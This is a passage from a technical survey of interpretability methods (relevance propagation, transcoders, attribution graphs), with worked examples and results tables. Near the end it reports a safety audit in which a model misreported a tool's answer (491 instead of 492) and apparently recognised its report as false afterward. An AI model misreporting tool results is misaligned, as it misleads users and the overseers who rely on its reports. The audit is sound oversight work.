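Here $g$ and $u$ are two linear projections of the normalised residual stream, and $s$ is the frozen sigmoid of $g$. If $s = 0.5$, $g = 2$ and $u = 3$, then $h = sgu = 3$. The gradient with respect to $g$ is $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$, and multiplying by $g$ gives a score of 3. The score for $u$ is also 3, so the total is 6, twice the true value. The *half rule* halves both gradients, so each score becomes 1.5 and the total is 3.

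Arora and colleagues explain why the factor is always two. With $s$ frozen, multiplying the MLP's input by $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha^2$. For such a function, the gradient times the input is twice the output, by Euler's theorem. Without the half rule, the error would grow with depth, and a path through ten gated MLPs would receive $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times its proper share.

### Two ways to handle attention

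An attention head's weights and the value vectors it averages both depend on the input. Ali and colleagues show that when the two are correlated, the ordinary gradient adds or removes relevance. They fix this by treating the attention weights as constants. The head then becomes a linear layer, so all its relevance passes to the values and none to the queries and keys, which determine the weights.

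Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, argue that stopping relevance at the softmax avoids the problem of attributing nonlinear attention instead of solving it. They treat the product of weights and values like a gate and give half the relevance to each. The relevance of a weight $A_j$ then passes back through the softmax to the attention score $e_j$:

$$R(e_j) = e_j\Big(R(A_j) - A_j \sum_k R(A_k)\Big)$$

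AttnLRP again splits the result equally, this time between the query and the key. Its softmax formula is equivalent to ordinary gradient times input, so AttnLRP only needs to change the backward pass at the two products.

The softmax step does not conserve relevance among the scores. If all the scores are 0, each of $N$ tokens has a weight of $1/N$, but the formula gives every score zero relevance. Achtibat and colleagues regard the uniform weights as a hidden bias that absorbs the relevance not assigned to the scores. They argue that assigning all the relevance to the scores makes the calculation numerically unstable.

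Relevance propagation may also miss the effect of position. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignored positional encoding, the part of the input that represents where each token is, and that this, too, violates conservation. In GPT-2, the starting vector includes a position vector, so a method that scores only the tokens misses the position's share of the relevance. Llama models encode position inside the attention calculation, so freezing the attention weights assigns no relevance to position.

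### When the scores add up to the metric

Even with a conserving rule for every operation, scores add up to the metric only if the scored components cover every path from the input to the output. The residual stream vectors at all positions cover every path, but the neurons in one MLP layer don't cover the paths that go around the MLP through the residual stream.

Biases are another source of missing relevance. If a unit's inputs contribute 6 and −2 and its bias contributes 1, the inputs together receive only four fifths of its relevance. Bach and colleagues restored the total by counting each bias as an extra unit. Ali and colleagues attributed the small discrepancies that remained under their own rules to biases. Llama 3.1, the main model that Arora and colleagues studied, has no biases in its linear layers.

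Conservation also requires each score to be the *activation* times the coefficient. RelP multiplies the coefficient by the *change* in activation between two prompts:

$$\hat{\Delta}_u = \rho_u \cdot \big(u(x') - u(x)\big)$$

Adding these scores across a layer gives $\sum_u \rho_u\,u(x') - \sum_u \rho_u\,u(x)$. If relevance is conserved, the second sum is the metric on the original prompt. The scores then add up to the true change in the metric only if the first sum equals the metric on the counterfactual prompt. In general it does not, because the coefficients $\rho_u$ come from the original prompt, with every frozen part at its value there.

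The gate example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a unit $x$ feeds both factors, with $g = 2x$ and $u = 3x$, and $s$ is fixed at 0.5. Then $h = 3x^2$, so at $x = 1$ the gradient is 6, while the half-rule coefficient is 3.

| Change in $x$ | True effect on $h$ | Gradient estimate | Half-rule estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | −3 | −6 | −3 |
| 1 to 0.5 | −2.25 | −3 | −1.5 |
| 1 to 0.9 | −0.57 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

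The half rule is exact when the patch sets the unit to zero, but it captures only about half the effect of a small change. The gradient is accurate for small changes but not when the patch sets the unit to zero. A counterfactual prompt can produce either kind of change, so we can't use conservation to predict which coefficient will agree better with patching.

The half rule also assumes that a unit influences both factors. If $x$ feeds only $g$, and $u$ stays at 3, then setting $x$ to zero lowers $h$ by 3. The gradient estimates this change exactly, but the half rule gives −1.5.

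### How well RelP agrees with patching

RelP takes the same three passes as attribution patching. The original paper, *RelP*, compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts, in which the counterfactual swaps the two names. It scored the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, summing the scores over each vector's coordinates. The table shows each method's correlation with activation patching, listing attribution patching first and RelP second.

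| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.753, 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551, 0.993 | 0.961, 0.982 | 0.671, 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.740, 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507, 0.967 | 0.981, 0.986 | 0.728, 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501, 0.948 | 0.879, 0.903 | 0.695, 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717, 0.981 | 0.933, 0.965 | 0.684, 0.922 |
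| Qwen2-7B | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.395, 0.569 | 0.230, 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.391, 0.769 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The largest improvement was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where attribution patching had almost no correlation with the true effects. The gains for attention outputs were mostly small because attribution patching already did well there. They exceeded 0.04 only in GPT-2 Large and Qwen2-7B, and RelP did slightly worse in GPT-2 Small.

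A few influential components may explain part of the MLP result. The first MLP in GPT-2 Small acts like an extension of the token embedding, and Nanda had already found that linear approximations are unreliable there. RelP's estimates for this MLP were much closer to the patching results. A model has few MLPs, so a large error on one can greatly reduce the correlation.

Correlation also does not measure whether the scores are the right size. Doubling every score does not change the correlation, so a method could have a correlation of 1 while underestimating every effect by half. Any systematic error from the half rule in the gated models, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, could therefore go unnoticed.

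RelP agreed least with patching in the largest model, Qwen2-7B. Its correlations there were 0.549 to 0.622, so its scores account for only 30% to 39% of the variance in the patching effects. Because the evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and one task, we can't tell whether the weaker agreement is due to size or to something particular to Qwen2-7B.

A second experiment tested how well RelP selects circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. It used the SAEs that Marks and colleagues had trained on the model, built the circuits from 300 examples, and tested them on 100 others. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, which needs several times as much computation. RelP did somewhat better for circuits of neurons, and for circuits of learned features once the error terms of the attention and MLP layers were removed. Removing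 the residual stream's error terms severely damaged performance, so the circuits still depended on information that the learned features did not capture.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Two procedures now share the name RelP. The original paper lists frozen attention as an available rule but does not use it in its experiments. Arora and colleagues, who developed their method at the same time and adopted the name for simplicity, do freeze attention. The high correlations in the table above therefore don't show how well the version with frozen attention agrees with patching.

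Attribution with frozen attention cannot explain why the model attended where it did. Suppose a head reads values of 1 and 0 from two tokens, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so its output is 0.9. On the counterfactual prompt, a different query reverses the weights and the output falls to 0.1. Patching the query has an effect of −0.8. With frozen attention, the query's coefficient is zero, so its score is zero. The values' scores are also zero because the values did not change, so none of the change in output is attributed to the query or the values.

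In the IOI task, freezing attention would give earlier heads no credit for changing where the name movers attend, even though patching those heads changes the answer. The omission may be less serious for subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts have the same structure and a head may attend to the same positions in both. A researcher would need to check this by comparing the attention weights on the two prompts.

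*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence for freezing attention. It compares LRP scores for BERT, an older transformer, with the changes in output when one input token is removed at a time. On film reviews from SST, scores with frozen attention had a correlation of 0.52 with these changes, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews from IMDB, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Freezing helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be better in early ones.

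One possible reason is that the softmax gradient poorly predicts the effects of large changes. When several attention scores are large but similar, the gradient barely distinguishes between them, though removing one of the tokens could have a large effect. But these results do not settle the question for internal units. When attention is frozen, an input token can still receive credit through its value vectors, but a unit that acts only through queries or keys receives none. Results were also mixed in a second test, which removed many tokens in order of relevance, with AttnLRP doing slightly better on SST and worse on IMDB.

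### Choosing rules for each architecture

Attribution patching works on any differentiable model without modification, but LRP needs a suitable rule for every kind of operation, a limitation that *RelP* acknowledges. A researcher who moves from GPT-2 to Llama has to replace the rule for GELU with one for SiLU, freeze a different form of normalisation, and add the half rule for gated MLPs. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many alternative MLPs, also need rules for the routing network. Achtibat and colleagues describe routing as particularly difficult because it combines softmax, multiplication and normalisation.

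For linear layers, the $\gamma$-rule is an alternative to the $\varepsilon$-rule that favors positive contributions to reduce noise. Achtibat and colleagues used it for vision transformers but not for language models, where they saw no noise.

An omitted LRP rule is easy to miss because the program still returns a valid gradient and reports no error. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early transformer versions of LRP applied its rules only inside attention blocks, not MLP blocks. A comparison with "LRP" may therefore test a method quite different from the one a reader expects.

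Some recent work tries to reduce the number of separate rules. *HiLRP* (2026), a method for vision transformers, defines its rules by mathematical form rather than module name. It divides attention into linear maps, products of two activations, normalisations or gates, and aggregation, so the same rule applies to any product in standard attention or a variant. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) works at a lower level, passing relevance through the individual operations that the software records when it computes a gradient. LXT, a library from the AttnLRP team, supplies ready-made rules for Llama and other models. These tools save work, but the researcher still has to decide whether to freeze attention and how to divide the credit for a product.

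### Conservation and causal accuracy

True patching effects often don't add up to the metric, so scores that add up to it exactly can still be wrong. In the earlier example where the metric is $2ab$, the two single-unit effects total −4, while the metric is 2. The half rule assigns each unit a relevance of 1, which conserves the total of 2 but predicts only half of each effect. When units interact, a method can't both conserve relevance and match every single-unit effect.

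Many different sets of scores also have the right total. You et al. give the example of $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs of 2, 3 and 4, so that $y = 24$. A program that first multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ assigns 12 units of relevance to $x_3$ and 6 to each of the others. If it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, $x_1$ gets 12 and the others get 6 each. Both sets add up to 24, but setting any one input to zero removes the full 24. The scores depend on the order of multiplication, even though the order has no effect on the function.

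You et al. found the same problem in a small trained network that classified handwritten digits. Its attention had no softmax, so they could group the matrix products in two ways without changing any output. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions correlated at only 0.79 with each other, and at 0.07 and −0.07 with the effect of removing each pixel. Standard attention has a softmax between the two products, which makes this regrouping impossible, but the scores may still depend on other implementation choices.

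Conserving methods also divide credit inside an MLP differently. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits the model's activations into components and carries these forward through the network, with attention weights and neuron activations frozen. It divides each neuron's output among the components with a softmax, so all the shares are positive. Suppose two components contribute 2 and −1 to a neuron's input. LRP gives them 200% and −100% of the neuron's relevance, while DePass gives them about 95% and 5% of its output. Both pairs of shares sum to 100%, but only LRP's show that the second component opposed the first.

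Integrated gradients provides a more direct test because its scores add up to the difference between the metric on the input and on a baseline. In You and colleagues' BERT experiments, the correlation between these scores and the effect of removing tokens was −0.05 on SST and 0.00 on IMDB. The original RelP experiments did not freeze attention, so conservation was not guaranteed, but RelP scores still had correlations above 0.95 with patching effects for MLP outputs in several models.

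Researchers have nevertheless used conservation to find bad rules. The collapse at layer normalisation clearly violated it, and fixing this improved Ali and colleagues' results on every dataset. Conservation is also useful for checking code. In a model without biases and with attention frozen, if each residual stream activation is multiplied by its coefficient and the results are summed over all positions, the total should equal the metric at every layer. If the total is too large below a gated MLP but correct above it, the code probably omits the half rule there.

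## Transcoders and attribution graphs

RelP passes credit through an MLP's neurons and needs a separate rule for each nonlinear operation. Replacing the MLP with a transcoder removes the need for these rules, because researchers can then trace credit directly from one learned feature to another. An *attribution graph* shows the result for one prompt. Most of its nodes are learned features, and its edges measure how much each node contributes to the next, from the prompt's tokens to the predicted word.

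### Training a transcoder

A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding its input $x$, it tries to predict the output that the MLP computes from $x$:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x)\rVert_1$, so the transcoder learns to match the MLP's output with few active features. The language model does not change. Feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$ (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines its activation, and a decoder vector $d_i$ (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which is scaled by that activation and added to the output.

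Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a feature before an MLP contributes to a feature after it. With SAEs, the influence passes through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. If the two features have activations $z$ and $z'$, and $y$ is the MLP's output, the usual gradient score is

$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

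The last factor depends on how active every neuron is, so the score applies to only one prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Patching on one prompt may show that this feature activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fails to activate it.

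With transcoders, the neurons drop out of the calculation. Feature $i$ in one layer adds $z_i d_i$ to the residual stream, and feature $j$ in a later layer reads the stream through $e_j$. Apart from the rescaling by normalisation, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ at the same token is

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt. The dot product comes from the weights alone and holds for every input.

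The weights can also help identify a feature without running the model. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by each token's embedding shows which tokens activate it most directly. For one feature in GPT-2 small's first layer, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests it responds to Polish surnames. Transcoder features seem no harder to interpret than SAE features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

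### Per-layer, cross-layer and skip versions

The transcoder described above is a *per-layer* transcoder, which imitates one MLP and writes only to that MLP's output. Models often strengthen the same signal in many successive layers, and a set of per-layer transcoders learns a new copy of the feature in each layer. For example, one graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features.

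Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, addressed this with a *cross-layer* transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder for the MLP at that layer and for every later MLP. The predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ is a sum over features from all layers up to that point:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

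Here $a^{\ell'}$ contains the feature activations at layer $\ell'$. All the layers train together, and the loss sums their prediction errors. The sparsity penalty passes each activation through a tanh function, which levels off, so a very active feature is penalized little more than a moderately active one. The activation function is JumpReLU, which leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

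On the Copenhagen prompt, the cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in layer 1. On one prompt with a capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths are easier to read but can hide computation. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers, an interaction missing from the cross-layer graph. If the model uses this interaction, the cross-layer transcoder produces the right output by a different mechanism from the model's.

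The extra decoders also increase the compute needed for training. A model with 12 layers needs 12 sets of decoders for per-layer transcoders but $12 + 11 + \dots + 1 = 78$ for a cross-layer one. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training 2 million cross-layer features would take about 210 hours on an H100 data-centre GPU for Gemma 2 2B, and 5 million features about 3,844 hours for the 9B model. They found that cross-layer transcoders matched or outperformed per-layer ones for the same amount of training compute, because they needed far fewer features.

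A *skip* transcoder is an alternative that takes less compute and adds a linear map from the MLP's input straight to its output. The map handles the linear part of the MLP's behaviour, so the sparse features need to capture only the rest. Shabalin, Piotrowski and colleagues compared these designs in a joint report by several research groups, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. In GPT-2, skip transcoders predicted MLP outputs more accurately than ordinary per-layer ones, but the resulting graphs did not account for more of the computation. The suggested explanation is that the linear map carries errors forward from earlier layers. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, skip connections seemed to help somewhat, though less than cross-layer decoders.

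### Building an attribution graph

The researcher first replaces all the model's MLPs with transcoders, which gives a *replacement model*. When this model runs by itself, its errors accumulate, because each layer receives slightly wrong input from the layers before it. The researcher therefore adapts it to the prompt under study by running the original model on that prompt and freezing the attention weights and normalisation divisors at the values from that run. At every layer and position, the researcher also adds back the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction as a constant, called an *error node*.

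Ameisen and colleagues call the result the *local* replacement model. Its activations and logits match the original model's exactly on this prompt by construction, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. A transcoder that always predicted zero would match just as well, because the error nodes would supply its entire missing output.

The graph has four kinds of nodes: the prompt's token embeddings, the features active at each position, the error nodes and the logits of likely next tokens. For an edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$, let $a_s$ be the source's activation, $d_s^{\ell}$ its decoder vector for layer $\ell$ and $e_t$ the target's encoder vector. The edge is then

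$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\ell})^{\top} J_{\ell}\, e_t$$

The frozen Jacobian $J_{\ell}$ is a matrix describing how a change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and the source's position affects the target. It adds up all the linear routes through the residual stream and attention heads with fixed weights. It leaves out routes through other MLPs because the features there are nodes with their own edges. For a per-layer transcoder, the sum over $\ell$ has only one term.

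Suppose a source feature has an activation of 2.0 and its weight to the target is 0.3. The edge is $2.0 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. If another feature contributes 0.25 and an error node contributes 0.15, the target's total input is 1.0, since the incoming edges always add up to the total input, ignoring biases. The two features explain 85% of this input, and the 15% from the error node is unexplained.

An edge describes the target's input, which can change by less or more than its activation does. Halving the source's activation would lower the target's input from 1.0 to 0.7. The target's activation would also fall to 0.7 if its JumpReLU threshold were 0.5, but it would fall to zero if the threshold were 0.8.

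One backward pass from a target node gives all of its incoming edges. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, contrast this exact calculation with gradient methods for SAE features, which only approximate the effects. The edges are exact for the local replacement model, but they may misrepresent the original model.

A prompt activates roughly a hundred features at each token, and even a short one can produce millions of edges. To select the important ones, the program takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. In the example, the three inputs get shares of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. If $A$ is now the matrix of these shares, $A^2$ describes influence over two steps, $A^3$ over three steps, and so on. The total influence of each node on every other is

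$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

If the target supplied half of a logit's input, the first source's influence on that logit through the target would be $0.5 \times 0.60 = 0.30$. By default, the program keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence on the logits, then keeps the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically leaves about one node in ten and one edge in 500. Because the calculation uses absolute values, influence does not show whether a node supports the answer. Inputs of +3 and −2 to the same node get shares of 60% and 40%, even though the second opposes the first.

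Researchers then label the remaining features and combine similar ones into *supernodes*, which takes time and judgement. The graph also omits inactive features unless researchers add them, so it can miss a feature whose suppression matters. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, questions about well-known people suppress the features for declining to answer, so explaining a wrong answer may require knowing why those features stayed off.

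Each graph covers one prompt. Transcoder weights are the same for every prompt, so in principle they could give a general map of the connections between features, but Ameisen and colleagues found most of that map difficult to read. Millions of features share the residual stream, and many pairs are connected by large weights but are never active together. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active on the same text removes many of these spurious links. It also hides real inhibition, because a feature that reliably switches another off is never active alongside it.

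### The same linearisation as RelP

Attribution graphs and the version of RelP that Arora and colleagues use both approximate the model outside the MLP by freezing attention weights and normalisation divisors, so credit passes backwards through a linear network. Inside the MLP, RelP needs special rules for activation functions and gates, which a transcoder bypasses. The transcoder's own activation function needs no special rule, because for an active ReLU feature the slope and RelP's ratio $\sigma(z)/z$ are both 1.

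RelP and attribution graphs therefore differ mainly in the units they score. RelP scores neurons that are already in the model, while an attribution graph scores features from a separately trained network and needs error nodes for what that network misses. Ameisen and colleagues note that researchers can build the graph from neurons instead and keep the remaining steps. RelP usually gives each unit a signed score for the change between two prompts, whereas an attribution graph needs no counterfactual input and usually ranks its nodes by unsigned influence. Because both methods freeze attention, neither can explain why a head attended where it did.

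### Replacement and graph completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues introduced them, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines them concisely. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the logits that traces back to the prompt's tokens through features alone. The *graph completeness score* is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, averaged over nodes in proportion to their influence on the logits. Both scores are best at 1, unlike the completeness of a circuit, which is best at 0.

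To extend the earlier example, suppose the target feature is the logit's only input. The first source gets 80% of its input from token embeddings and 20% from an error node, and the second gets all of its input from token embeddings.

| Node | Influence on the logit | Share of input not from errors |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Target feature | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| First source | 0.60 | 0.80 |
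| Second source | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The replacement score is $0.60 \times 0.80 + 0.25 = 0.73$. The completeness score is the weighted average of the last column, $2.58/2.85 = 0.91$. Completeness is higher because it counts each step that the features explain, even when the path later runs into an error, while replacement counts only paths that features explain all the way back to the tokens.

When pruning removes a feature, the calculation treats its contribution as an error, so smaller graphs have lower scores. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for one prompt that asks for an acronym:

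| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Graph completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Training transcoders with fewer active features can also produce a small graph. Shabalin and colleagues found that combining this with pruning worked better. They recommend training with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

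A replacement model can match the original's predictions more closely and still get a lower replacement score. When Shabalin and colleagues trained GPT-2's transcoders further to make the whole replacement model match the original's predictions, the divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

### How closely the replacement matches the model

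Ameisen and colleagues carried out most of their measurements on an 18-layer research model. Their largest cross-layer transcoder for it had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active at each token. When this transcoder replaced all the MLPs, without error nodes, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's about 50% of the time. The test was harder than ordinary text because it included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Adding error nodes restores the original output, which hides the mismatch between the two models.

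The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, even with 30 million features and 235 active at each token. The case studies on Haiku therefore used a less accurate replacement than the main evaluation did.

Cross-layer transcoders matched the original model's predictions more often than per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features. They also did better on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability. On one prompt about contacting a patent examiner, the cross-layer and per-layer graphs had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). Longer paths in the per-layer graph may explain its lower replacement score. If features supply 80% of the input at every step, 64% of the influence along a two-step path bypasses error nodes, compared with 41% along a four-step path.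 Shabalin and colleagues also found an advantage for cross-layer transcoders in GPT-2, even with equal numbers of parameters, though they did not consider it dramatic.

Both kinds of transcoder did much better than a baseline made of neurons. For this baseline, Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron with an activation below a chosen threshold to zero, since strongly active neurons are easier to interpret. This is a demanding test for neurons, because many weak activations may matter together, and the result does not apply to methods such as RelP that keep all the neurons.

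To test whether the graphs predict the effects of interventions, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. A feature's influence on the logits predicted the change in the model's output better than its direct edge to the logits did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did. For pairs of features, the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the change in the later feature's activation.

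This correlation is encouraging but probably overstates the agreement. The experiments kept attention weights fixed, so they could not detect effects that work by changing attention. They also used *constrained patching*, which changes a feature's contribution to several MLP outputs and holds those outputs fixed while the change takes effect. Within those layers, a direct effect on another feature agrees with the graph almost automatically. Effects that continue through further features are the real test of the graph's predictions.

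A separate comparison applied the same perturbations to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over later layers, so an edge between features in nearby layers is more trustworthy than a long chain of edges.

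### The Dallas example

The best-known attribution graph describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence that the model works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas, and that it also uses a memorised association between Dallas and Austin.

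In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-name features both activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses the intermediate step.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on the original model by pushing each group's activations below zero. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the group for capitals nearly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the group for capitals, the model continued with words that did not name capitals. The researchers had labelled and grouped the features before running these tests, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

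The most direct test replaced the features for one US state with those for another. Lindsey and colleagues built a second graph from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of California features in the position the Texas group had occupied. They then inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Some swaps to places that are not US states also worked but needed stronger activations.

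Hanna and colleagues reproduced the case in Gemma 2 2B. They multiplied the Texas activations by −4 and raised the California ones to 10 times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.303. These interventions push the features well beyond their natural range, so they do not show how much of the normal answer depends on those features. Arora and colleagues later reproduced the case with neurons instead of learned features.

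The Dallas example is also one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms.

### Tracing attention scores

Many failures come from frozen attention patterns. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original kind of attribution graph shows an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but not why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question, it shows that the model copied the letter B, but not how the model chose that option.

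Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to attention scores. In a standard head, the score between a query position $q$ and a key position $k$ is $x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\,x_k$, where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual stream vectors and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix. Writing each vector as a sum of SAE features gives

$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\,x_k = \sum_{i,j} f_i(x_q)\,f_j(x_k)\;v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,v_j + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

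Each term in the sum belongs to a pair of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. If the query feature's activation is 2, the key feature's activation is 1.5 and the weight between them is 0.4, the pair adds 2 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the score.

The researcher also has to know which heads are responsible for an edge in the graph. This is difficult with transcoders because an edge can span several layers. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a signal crossing three layers can go through any head or stay in the residual stream at each layer, which gives $13^3 = 2{,}197$ routes even before counting intermediate positions. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Each route along an edge then passes through at most one head, so the heads' contributions can be listed separately.

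Without transcoders, however, edges through an MLP again depend on gradients that hold only for one prompt. Kamath and colleagues had also tried methods that keep a sparse replacement for the MLPs and add one for attention, but the combined reconstruction errors were so large that error nodes dominated the graphs.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads attended to "Sally" partly because it was a name and partly because features there marked it as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features in the key calculation of 3–10% of the model's heads, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". They needed to change fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention of all the others, which suggests that other heads had been compensating, as in the self-repair experiments.

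Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how Haiku checks the statement that a banana is yellow. They found that one set of attention heads attended more strongly when the colour and the fruit matched, and another set when they did not. They had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and then compare it with the colour in the question. Replacing the "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the query calculation changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

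These scores still do not fully explain attention, because softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the scores of all the others. A head may attend to one word mainly because something lowered the score of another, and the researcher has to look for such cases by hand. On the multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues traced the choice of B to features marking the correct answer, but error nodes prevented them from finding how the model computed those features.

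### Open libraries and use in audits

Most researchers build attribution graphs with circuit-tracer, an open library that Hanna and colleagues released in 2025. It computes and prunes the graph, displays it for labelling, and runs interventions on the selected features. It can also explain a logit difference, which makes its results easier to compare with patching results. The first versions handled models with up to 14 billion parameters. The library's PyPI page now lists per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-OSS 20B. People can also make graphs for some models on the Neuronpedia website without installing anything.

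EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released Attribute, another program for building attribution graphs, and clt-training, a library for training cross-layer transcoders. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* describes clt-training as suited to researchers with few GPUs. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents another library for training cross-layer transcoders, which *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) combined with circuit-tracer to study how probes acquire their information. Graphs that include attention are now also available outside Anthropic, in a version from the OpenMOSS team that traces attention scores (Neuronpedia, 2026). *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied per-layer transcoders to a Gemma 3 model that also processes images.

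The software version can affect a published score. In January 2026, Decode Research, which maintains circuit-tracer, fixed a bug that affected graphs made with skip transcoders. The program had ignored the skip connection when calculating the error nodes, which made them too large. Replacement scores from earlier skip-transcoder graphs of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 may therefore be too low.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a safety audit that used an attribution graph. The auditors gave the model a tool that returned 492 as the answer to a math problem whose correct answer was 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the auditors investigated whether the model was deliberately misrepresenting the result.

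The graph suggested a less worrying cause. One route led from the tool's output to 492. A stronger one led to 491 from an answer the model had computed while reading the question, before it called the tool. Anthropic concluded that the model had attended to its earlier calculation and had not set out to deceive. However, features for deception and mistakes became active again after the model wrote 491, and a second method for interpreting activations also suggested that the model then recognised its report as false.

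This graph used crosscoders, a related kind of network that learns one set of features for several layers, so it is not direct evidence about transcoders. The account of the case also doesn't mention any intervention on the two routes. The graph gave the auditors a specific explanation other than deliberate deception, but they could have tested that explanation more directly by suppressing the precomputed answer and checking whether the model then reported 492.

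## Errors introduced by learned features

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, so it misrepresents the original model if the two reach the same output by different steps. Scores for the original model's own neurons avoid this risk because they don't rely on a replacement.

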